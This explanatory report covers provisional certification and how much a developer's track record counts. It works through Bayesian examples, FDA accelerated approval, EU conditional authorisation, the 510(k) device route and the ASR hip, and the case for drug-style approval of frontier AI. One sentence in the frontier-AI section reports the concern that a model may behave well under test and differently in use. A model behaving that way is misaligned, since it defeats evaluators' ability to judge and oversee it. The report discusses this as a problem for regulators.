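# Provisional certification of new AI systems and the weight of a developer's track record

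## What provisional certification is and what a track record can show

Certification is a statement by someone other than the maker that a product meets a set of requirements. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines it as a declaration by an independent body that a system meets pre-established criteria, so an independent evaluation has to come first. Where the law forbids sale or use without the certificate, certification amounts to a licence.

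Provisional certification is permission to sell, deploy or operate a product that a certifier grants before the product has a full evaluation record, meaning all the tests and experience in use that the certifier would normally require. The permission carries conditions or limits on scope or time. For example, a drug may reach pharmacies while a trial of its benefits is still running, a driverless car may carry passengers in a few districts of one city, and an AI company may open a new model to chosen customers before the public. Different industries use different names for these arrangements.

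Provisional certification decisions tend to rely on a developer's track record, which consists of the documented results, incidents and conduct of its earlier products. Vouching is when a certifier counts the record of an earlier product, an organisation or a person as evidence for a newcomer. A veto is when a certifier lets a bad record block or withdraw permission, whatever the newcomer's own tests show. A regulator can practise either without the other. For example, it might require the same tests of every applicant, however distinguished, and still turn away a company that falsified results in the past.

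### What fills the gap

The simplest substitute for missing evidence is a promise to supply it later, called a post-market obligation. It requires the maker to conduct a study, submit a report or monitor the product after it is in use. It provides almost no information about the product on the day of the decision. Its value depends on whether the maker finishes the study and whether the certifier acts on a bad result.

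An earlier product is evidence about a new one, provided the two really are similar. The certifier compares the new product with a reference product that has already been accepted, and concentrates on the differences. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the US route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a French railway rule that a change must leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before.

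A developer's track record is evidence about its people and methods, and so only indirectly about the product. Builders of safety-critical systems have long argued informally from their track records. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, paraphrase the argument as "trust us to have built this system right because we have built similar ones". A record can remain relevant when the design changes, but a change of staff, budget or deadline may undermine it without showing up in the product's specification. The US National Academies also warned, in a study of software dependability, that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

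### Letting a bad product in, keeping a good one out

A certifier without the full evaluation record can err in either direction, and a stricter rule applied to the same evidence only exchanges some wrong approvals for wrong refusals. Suppose that a sound product brings its users a benefit B over some period, that a defective one does them a net harm H, and that the certifier puts the chance of a defect at q. Release does more good than harm on average when

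(1 − q) × B > q × H, or equivalently H/B < (1 − q)/q.

If q is 50%, the harm has to be smaller than the benefit, but if q is 10%, the harm can be up to nine times the benefit. The same state of knowledge can therefore justify releasing a calendar app and refusing a pacemaker.

Refusals also do harm that this sum leaves out. NTIA reports a concern that requiring AI systems to be certified before release would favour companies already in the market, and concludes that regulators must balance proof of trustworthiness against ease of entry. Vouching makes this problem worse, because a newcomer without a track record has to provide full evidence while an established firm can provide less.

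### Five clean releases

Suppose a developer has issued five releases, and full testing found all five clean, meaning free of serious defects. How likely is the sixth to be clean? Assume that every release has the same unknown probability q of being defective, independently of the others. Assume also that, before seeing any of them, the certifier regards every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n releases of which s were defective, Bayes' theorem gives each value of q a weight proportional to q^s × (1 − q)^(n − s). The average of q under those weights is the chance that the next release is defective:

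P(next release defective) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With five releases and no defects, this gives a 1/7 chance, about 14%, that the next release is defective. One defective release among the five doubles the risk to 2/7, about 29%.

A sixth clean release would lower the estimated chance of a defect from 1/7 to 1/8, a fall of less than two percentage points, while a defective one would raise it to 2/8, a rise of almost eleven. The failure would move the estimate six times as far because the record has made a failure surprising. This gives some support to certifiers who offer little credit for one more success and react sharply to a single failure. It does not justify refusing certification after a failure in every case, since strong test results on the new release could still outweigh it.

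Now drop the assumption that testing finds everything. If the tests catch only half of all defective releases, a release looks clean with probability 1 − q/2, and five clean results leave

P(next release defective) = ∫₀¹ q(1 − q/2)⁵ dq ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − q/2)⁵ dq = 40/147 ≈ 27%.

Five clean results from tests that miss half of all failures are only slightly better evidence than four clean results and one failure from perfect tests. With the weaker tests, the developer would need twelve clean results in a row to bring the estimated risk back down to 14%.

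Finally, go back to perfect tests, but suppose there is an even chance that the sixth product differs so much from the earlier five that their record has no bearing on it. If it does differ that much, the certifier is back at the starting figure of 1/2. The chance that the product is clean becomes

½ × 6/7 + ½ × ½ = 19/28 ≈ 68%.

For a record of n clean releases, the first term is ½ × (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is always less than ½, so the total stays below 75% even for a developer with a thousand clean releases.

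| What the certifier knows | Chance that the next release is defective | Harm-to-benefit ratio at which full release breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| No record at all | 1/2 (50%) | 1 |
| Five clean releases, perfect tests, like products | 1/7 (14%) | 6 |
| One defective release in five | 2/7 (29%) | 2.5 |
| Five clean results, tests catch half of defects | 40/147 (27%) | 2.7 |
| Five clean releases, even chance that the record is irrelevant | 9/28 (32%) | 2.1 |

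The uniform prior is also a choice. A certifier with good reason to expect about one defective release in twenty could start from a prior centred on 5%. Five clean releases would then lower the estimate only to about 4%, so most of the certifier's confidence would come from the prior.

### How many cases

Trusting a maker because its method has always worked is an old argument in software engineering. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) tests it with the same formula, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The paper concerns systems whose most quoted requirement, in civil aircraft, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It concludes that with the usual small values of n, there remains a significant probability that the next product will fall short. Littlewood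 and Strigini thought the formula was, if anything, optimistic, and noted that their field had a long history of strong claims for particular methods with little evidence behind them. Under the formula, reducing the chance of a defect to 1% takes 98 clean releases, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 998.

Testing the new product directly has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for some time without failure, an observer with no prior belief should give it an even chance of running that long again before it fails. Showing a median time to first failure of a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years on one machine. Others have made a similar argument about the road miles needed to prove a driverless car safe. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining a good process record with a long failure-free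 test would help, but not dramatically.

Zhao and colleagues gave the argument from past products what they believed to be its first formal model. They treat a development process as a source of products of varying quality, some of which contain no faults and will never fail. The assessor sees k earlier products from that process, each of which has handled n demands without failure, and uses them to judge how often the process yields a fault-free product. In one numerical illustration, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least nine in ten of the process's products are fault-free. Ten earlier products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce that doubt to about 2%. Using those ten products a hundred times as much leaves it at about 2%, whereas fifty products with 10,000 demands each reduce it to 0.05%. A faulty product in this illustration fails about once in a thousand demands,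 so 10,000 demands nearly always expose it, and further use adds almost nothing to what the assessor knows about the process. Stronger evidence has to come from more products, but Zhao and colleagues concede that fifty similar ones will seldom exist.

### How alike

According to Littlewood and Strigini, any forecast based on earlier products is open to two errors. The sample may misrepresent the population it comes from, and the new product may not belong to that population. More cases reduce the first error but not the second, which is why the 75% ceiling in the example does not move. Software engineers have no measure of similarity that would settle whether a new product belongs with the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether, and how closely, building a system that lands an aircraft automatically resembles building one that flies it by wire, and they had no answer. In ordinary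 engineering, a series of small, well-understood changes can justify trusting each generation on the strength of the last, though even there a stronger part may shift the strain to a weaker one. They reported that repairs to some large programs eventually become as likely to make matters worse as better.

The most convincing group of similar systems that Zhao and colleagues could describe was a company's product line, built by the same team with the same tools and verification steps, and with similar budgets and deadlines. A population such as "all programs of a certain size written to a certain standard" is far less persuasive, since further investigation might well reveal systematic differences among its members.

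A direct replacement for one particular system looks like the easiest case, and Littlewood and colleagues showed how quickly even that one becomes difficult. Suppose the old system is known to fail on a fraction p of demands, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. With no other information, the failure rate that the assessor should expect of the new system could be as high as

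1 − (1 − p) × c.

If the old system fails once in a thousand demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the successor is no worse, the upper bound on the successor's chance of failing on a given demand is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining doubt about the successor, so even an excellent record for the old system can't bring the bound much lower. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a successor that is worse fails every time, and tests on the new system would lower it.

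An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might take the old system's reliability as a cautious starting estimate and update it with the new system's test results. Littlewood and colleagues found that this gives optimistic predictions. For example, suppose the old system is equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one demand in ten, while the new one is equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one in a thousand. The new system then passes 100 tests without a failure. An assessor who uses the old system's odds will conclude that the new system is almost certainly faultless, since a one-in-ten fault would have shown up. But a system with a one-in-a-thousand fault passes 100 tests about nine times in ten, so on the correct odds the expected failure rate is nearly 180 times higher than the assessor believes.

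### How much the earlier tests could see

A record contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. Zhao and colleagues list reasons to distrust a record: the assessor may not know of every product in the population, may have picked the sample by a factor related to quality, or may not trust how failures were recorded. A maker that cares about its reputation has a motive to prevent faults but also to keep quiet about them.

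Their model also shows that a clean record can increase a regulator's doubt. The model includes both the chance that a product is faultless and the chance that it is faulty yet passes all its tests. In one example, a company seeking approval believes the second chance is at most 0.91%, while the regulator allows that it could be 9.8%. After fifty clean products, the company's doubt about its process falls from 5% to 0.05%, but the regulator's rises from 10% to 11%. For the regulator, a clean record fits a process that makes well-hidden faults about as well as one that makes none. The two disagree about how well the tests find faults, so more clean results of the same kind will not settle the dispute.

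A track record can also mislead when its data lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would record four failures without their type. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

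### What limits on scope, users and time change

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and set out the choices for a system whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance. Society can deploy it with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or set less stringent requirements, at least early in its working life. They wanted any looser requirement to be an open decision about acceptable risk, made without overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

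Limiting a certificate's scope can make the developer's earlier products a better guide to the new one. In the example, the new product had a 68% probability of being clean when there was an even chance that the record was irrelevant. If the certifier limits the new product to uses that the earlier products also served, and this cuts the chance of irrelevance to one in ten, the probability rises to 82%. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make scope central to their proposal for AI systems in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that good results at detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs are evidence that software can do that task, but don't settle whether it should guide referrals in a particular clinic. They propose that regulators permit reliance only as far as the evidence goes. If the justification later fails, the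 institution would narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it has already made.

Cutting the number of users to a twentieth, by contrast, cuts expected harm and expected benefit in the same proportion, so on its own it can't make a release worthwhile if the expected harm is greater. It does limit the harm from a mistake while evidence comes in. Take the developer with one defective release in five, whose next release has a 2/7 chance of being defective, and suppose that in a year a sound product does one unit of good and a defective one does ten units of harm. Full release is worth 5/7 − 10 × 2/7, or about −2.1 units a year, and a certifier should refuse it. A year's trial with a twentieth of the users is worth about −0.11. If monitoring exposes nine defective products in ten and the certifier withdraws them, full release in the following year is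 worth 5/7 − 10 × 2/7 × 1/10, or about +0.43. The trial and the release together are worth about +0.32.

Salako and Muhammad describe a deployment policy for driverless cars, developed by Bishop and colleagues, that uses the same idea. Operators expand in stages, and at each stage they decide how far to go next using a deliberately pessimistic forecast of failure-free driving, based on the safe operation so far. The calculation depends heavily on the nine in ten. A small group of users will seldom reveal a rare harm (one that affects one user in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000), so limiting the number of users to reduce early damage also slows the collection of evidence that would justify lifting the limit.

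What happens after the trial also depends on the certifier's ability and willingness to withdraw the product. If patients or customers rely on it by then and the certifier cannot or will not withdraw it, the second year is worth −2.1 again and the trial has only postponed the loss. A time limit helps because the maker must then bring evidence to keep its permission, instead of the certifier having to assemble a case for ending it.

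## Drugs approved before the evidence is complete

Regulators in the United States and the European Union let some drugs go on sale on the promise of later evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed the American version, accelerated approval, in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997, according to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, which tracks the cancer drugs approved this way. In Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*, Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, traces the idea to patient groups that wanted drugs still in development. The FDA could release these drugs sooner by accepting trials that measured something quicker to observe than patients' health. The EU version is the conditional marketing authorisation, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends and the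 European Commission grants.

### From first approval to final decision

Drug trials normally measure a clinical endpoint, meaning an effect on how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Such effects can take years to appear. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, used to predict the clinical one. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) stress that a change in the surrogate after treatment has to predict a change in the patient's health, and that correlation is not enough. For example, a drug may shrink tumours but be so toxic that patients live no longer.

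The FDA accepts some surrogates for ordinary approval because a body of evidence already ties them to patients' health. One example is lower LDL cholesterol, which predicts fewer heart attacks and strokes. For accelerated approval, the FDA also accepts surrogates without that evidence if it considers them "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

The drug must be for a serious condition with few existing treatments. The company submits trial results on a surrogate endpoint, and if the FDA is satisfied, the company may sell the drug for that one use, called an indication. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the indication to traditional approval, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the indication. One drug can have several indications at different stages.

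In the EU, the company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the data so far, that the drug meets an unmet medical need, and that the company is likely to be able to supply the missing data. The benefit of making the drug available immediately must also outweigh the risk of approving it without those data. The rules do not require a surrogate endpoint, so the missing data may be longer follow-up or a larger trial. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must renew it every year until it has met its obligations. The Commission can then replace it with a standard authorisation.

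An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a company with an unfinished trial keeps it until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. A European conditional authorisation must be renewed every year, which puts more of the burden on the company. Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, lost its EU authorisation in 2024 and its US approval in November 2025, but one drug is little evidence that yearly renewal explains the earlier EU withdrawal.

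### The 2022 reform

IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a commercial compilation of regulatory records and published studies, reports that before 2022 a company could receive accelerated approval with only a general commitment to finish its confirmatory trial, and that the FDA had limited means to enforce that commitment. This arrangement tended to delay trials, because patients who can already get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that may give them something else. When companies started the trial only after approval, the median delay was 18.5 months.

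In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA must now set the conditions of the confirmatory study before it grants approval, and it may require the study to be under way by then. The law gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and requires companies to report progress every 180 days instead of every year (USC Schaeffer Center, 2025). It also created a council within the FDA to keep the agency's use of the pathway consistent (FDA, *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*).

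Under the law, the FDA "may require, as appropriate" that a trial be under way, so it can still approve a drug without one. In guidance issued since the reform, the FDA set out three signs that a trial has started: a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and enrolment of the first patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and regulatory practice, and found that they generally welcomed the changes but still complained about prices and access.

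### Counting conversions and withdrawals

The FDA publishes running lists of accelerated approvals for cancer, which accounts for most such approvals. FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* lists 125 indications that moved to traditional approval, the latest on 14 July 2026, and FDA's *Ongoing* lists 56 that have not. FDA's *Withdrawn* records 31 withdrawals up to November 2024, and IntuitionLabs reports three more from 2026. About 79% of the roughly 159 cancer indications with a final result were therefore converted to traditional approval.

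Of the 344 accelerated approvals the FDA granted across all diseases between 1992 and 2024, it had converted 189 to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 were unresolved, according to a count by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research cited by IntuitionLabs. In the EU, EMA reports that eight of its 104 positive opinions in 2025 were for conditional authorisations. That figure covers only new authorisations and does not include how many earlier ones became standard or ended.

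Withdrawals tend to come late, so early counts make accelerated approval look safer than it is. Mezher (2018), in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, reported on a review by FDA officials of the pathway's first 25 years. Companies had withdrawn 5% of cancer indications but had not yet finished the required trials for 40%. A later cohort study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years.

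The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without proof that patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu et al., 2024) used public FDA data to identify 129 cancer indications with accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. For the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, it examined whether a confirmatory trial had shown an improvement in overall survival or quality of life. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%), while 10 (22%) were withdrawn and 7 (15%) were unresolved, but only 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit. Among all the indications that the FDA had converted, 19 conversions (40%) relied on overall survival and 21 (44%) on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

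*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* found similar results in a different sample, 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020. There was evidence of a survival benefit for 27, no such evidence for 30, and no answer yet for 33.

| Sample | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2024 (IntuitionLabs) | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |
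| Cancer, 1992–2022 (*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*) | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 (*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*) | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 |
| Cancer, more than five years of follow-up (Liu and colleagues) | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 |

Whether these figures justify the pathway depends on what counts as success, which also affects the break-even ratio of harm to benefit, (1 − q)/q. If every converted drug counts as good, 29 of the 39 resolved indications in the Liu sample succeeded, and a failed drug could do up to 2.9 times as much harm as a good one does benefit. If only the 20 drugs with a shown clinical benefit count as good, the limit falls to 20/26, or about 0.8. Most of the disagreement over accelerated approval concerns limits between these two. The second calculation is harsh, since some of the 26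 may yet prove useful and an unproven drug need not be harmful.

### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was an injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 based on a surrogate, a reduction in births before 37 weeks. Doctors hoped this would mean fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns, and the maker had to confirm that benefit in a second study, Trial 003.

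Trial 003, whose results came in 2019, found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company contested this, which led to a public hearing in 2022. The FDA's Commissioner and Chief Scientist announced the final withdrawal on 6 April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for about eight years before the trial results and for another four years after them.

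The 2022 reform addresses both delays, though unequally. Trial 003 was already under way when the FDA approved the drug, so a rule about starting early would not have shortened the first eight years, but enforceable enrolment targets might have. The faster withdrawal procedure is meant to shorten delays like that of the last four years.

Other approvals were withdrawn sooner. The FDA approved Avastin for a form of advanced breast cancer in February 2008 and withdrew that approval in November 2011. Pepaxto's approval for multiple myeloma lasted three days short of three years. According to IntuitionLabs, patients in its confirmatory trial had a higher risk of death with Pepaxto than with pomalidomide, the comparison drug.

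A failed trial does not always lead to a drug's withdrawal. Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, received accelerated approval in June 2020. One confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, and so did a second in June 2026. By August, the FDA had not announced a decision.

### Is the early access worth it?

Patients and companies mainly argue that the pathway gets drugs to patients sooner. Merck credits it with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years earlier. The early HIV drugs and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, also came through this pathway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That is three and a half months each on average, a substantial benefit for people with advanced cancer. Small companies also argue that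 they could not finance the development of some drugs without earlier revenue.

Critics reply that an average can hide many patients who gained nothing, and that prices seldom reflect the uncertainty about a drug's benefit. Their usual example is Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which received accelerated approval in 2021 at an initial price of $56,000 a year. Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned over the decision, and Biogen later dropped both the drug and its confirmatory trial. Some of Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees considered it a warning sign when a company turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after a drug had failed to earn full approval.

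Not all patient groups favour faster approval. At an FDA meeting with patient and consumer groups in December 2025, some participants worried that new methods would replace randomised trials, especially in accelerated approval.

Critics of late trials point to the record of missed deadlines. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, of which 35 had passed their original completion date. Four of these were between five and nearly twelve years late. The FDA's current list of 56 unconfirmed cancer indications includes at least 16 with trials originally due before the end of 2025. Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, has been on sale without confirmation since September 2009. The list can overstate the problem, because an indication stays on it until the FDA updates the drug's label or publishes a notice.

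Defenders answer that the delays have shrunk. IntuitionLabs compares cancer drugs approved up to 2013 with those approved from 2014 to 2024. The share with a trial already under way at approval rose from 63% to 85%, the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. The higher share is good evidence of improvement. The medians are weaker evidence because they leave out recent approvals that are still unresolved, which will include the slowest.

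Drugs that have waited a long time for confirmation are also probably worse, on average, than those the FDA has already converted to full approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high clinical benefit were completed in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others.

Critics of weak endpoints want confirmatory trials that can detect an effect on survival or quality of life. Edward Cliff, a member of Liu's team, recommended this in 2024 and said doctors should tell patients about any remaining uncertainty (Oncology Nursing News, 2024). Others reply that the law requires proof of clinical benefit, which need not mean longer life, and that survival can be hard to measure when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments,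 in his own words* (2025) reported that Tidmarsh, then the director of the FDA's drug centre, asked companies in October 2025 to avoid trials that allow such switching. Following that advice would give clearer results, but some patients in the comparison group would have to forgo a drug that may help them.

FDA officials have also argued that some failures show the approval system is working. If every drug were confirmed, "then the bar's too high", one official said at a conference covered in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Under Review By US FDA*. This is partly right, but it only justifies failures that the regulator corrects promptly, and the FDA did not correct Makena's promptly.

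### Whose record counts

A drug maker's reputation does little to make up for missing evidence. An established company and a new one must both show an effect on the surrogate and run a confirmatory trial. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation centres on "the molecule even more than the firm". They add that a company's good standing can raise its chance of approval and shorten the wait. Even a profitable company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because drug companies make more from new products than from old ones.

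The FDA also requires a drug that has succeeded in one disease to go through a trial in the next, and Keytruda's record shows why. By my count of the FDA's lists, 15 of Keytruda's accelerated indications have been converted to traditional approval, two have been withdrawn, and one is unresolved. The FDA approved it for small cell lung cancer on 17 June 2019, a week after converting its fourth indication, but that use was withdrawn less than two years later. Avastin lost its breast cancer indication, then won traditional approval for a brain cancer in 2017.

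In accelerated approval, the surrogate's track record matters most. A measurement that has predicted patients' health for many earlier drugs is much better evidence than one that has not. Tidmarsh said in October 2025 that the FDA would review its past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with patients' outcomes. If the agency does this thoroughly, it will know which surrogates it is right to rely on.

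### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress that it should create an FDA-like regime for AI, and several others have proposed licences for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power over drug companies, and Ezell examined whether the agency's method would transfer to AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

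Drug regulation needs both testing requirements and an approval decision. The regulator can dictate how a firm tests a drug because the firm needs its approval, and the approval is meaningful because it is based on those tests. Many AI rules have only one of these parts. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them.

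Frontier AI suits the method in some ways. A few well-known companies develop the leading models, and the cost of training may keep the number small. Training also takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out might notice a model that its developer had failed to report. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, which would make frontier AI a better candidate than most software.

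The first difficulty is defining the product. A molecule stays the same after approval, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Anyone with sufficient access can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and each change may alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product and how far a finding about one version applies to the next. Approval before sale may also come too late, because someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs as well as releases.

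Carpenter and Ezell give more weight to uncertainty about harm. Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and can estimate how often it occurs. For AI, it may be impossible to assign probabilities to the harms that people can list, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. They compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also cite the concern that a model may learn to behave well under test and differently in use. Even so, they reject imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

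Harm from AI may also spread beyond the people who chose to use a product, and beyond the country whose regulator approved it. A country with lax rules that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, but if it hosts a dangerous AI model, people elsewhere may suffer too. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider common international rules far more important for AI than for drugs. Enforcement is hard even within one country. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of these obligations, and 8 more studies were awaiting FDA review.

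Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA took most of a century to reach its present form. The 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market but gave it no veto over new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could start with lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them what they need to know before attempting full approval. They concede that the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough, and could be hard to undo.

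*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that draws on Carpenter and Ezell's work, is more favourable to approval regulation than they are. It urges governments to consider such regulation seriously for frontier models, and lists measures that should come first. The report and Carpenter and Ezell disagree more about how long to wait than about the difficulties. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk their most important objection, and it applies particularly to accelerated approval. The FDA can accept early evidence because it has some reason to think that a shrinking tumour predicts a longer or better life. A regulator of frontier AI would need a measurement with a comparable link to the harms it wants to prevent.

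## Medical devices cleared because they resemble earlier ones

The FDA makes a company test its drug again for each new disease, but it lets most medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a product already legally on sale, which the FDA calls a predicate. The route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires companies to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they start selling. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a lawyer's defence of the route, about 98% of the devices that need review before sale use it.

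A 510(k) clearance does not expire, and the company usually does not have to do further studies. It is provisional only in the sense that the FDA grants it without a full evaluation record and relies on the predicate device to make up for the missing evidence.

### The test of equivalence

Congress set up the system in 1976 and divided devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and the riskiest devices in class III. Class III devices are meant to go through premarket approval (PMA), in which the company must use clinical data to show that the device is safe and effective.

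FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains how the agency judges equivalence. The agency first checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, then compares their technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. A device that differs can still pass if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

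The company must describe its tests and report the results, but many are laboratory tests, and the FDA does not usually require a trial in patients. Clearance therefore means the device appears no worse than its predicate, the earlier device it resembles, which may not have been through a trial either. A predicate can be a device on sale before 28 May 1976, or one that the FDA cleared because it resembled another predicate.

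Comparisons between new devices and their predicates can form a chain over decades. If the FDA is right 95% of the time when it judges a new device to be no worse than its predicate, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A later improvement may make up for an earlier mistake, so the tenth device is not necessarily worse than the first, but nobody has compared the two.

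The evidence at the top of a chain can be hard to find. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines 11 meshes that each have more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no evidence about them, and six have no public summary. The summaries for the other three mention laboratory tests without giving details or results, and contain no clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish.

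### The ancestry of the ASR hip

The ASR XL, an artificial hip from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball attached to the thigh bone and a metal cup fixed in the pelvis. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, but Congress had let such devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring premarket approval (PMA). In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a timetable for these decisions. At the end of 2012, companies could still use the 510(k) route for 19 types of class III device.

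*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced DePuy's ASR XL through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its clearance focused on three features: a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal moving against metal, and balls 57 to 63 mm wide, which were larger than those of the total hip replacements among its predicates. DePuy cited different predicates for different features, and none had all three. Most predicates for the porous surface were not metal-on-metal hips, and some predicates for the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which the metal ball moves against the patient's own cartilage.

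The metal-on-metal feature traced back to three hips from before 1976, the McKee–Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed revision, a further operation to repair or replace the implant, much more often than patients with other hips. Another metal-on-metal hip, the Metasul, had good clinical evidence behind it, but its cup had a layer of plastic between two metal parts and its balls were at most 32 mm wide, so its record was of little help in judging the ASR XL.

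More relevant evidence existed abroad. DePuy had introduced a related implant, the ASR resurfacing, in 2003. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian joint registry first reported high revision rates for it in 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the ASR XL. In September 2008 the registry reported a high rate for the XL as well. Between nine months and a year after surgery, the XL's revision rate was 2.6 times that of other conventional hips, and the gap later grew.

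In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 people had received one of the two versions, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Many lived in countries whose own regulators had accepted the implant, so the American route accounts for only part of the harm.

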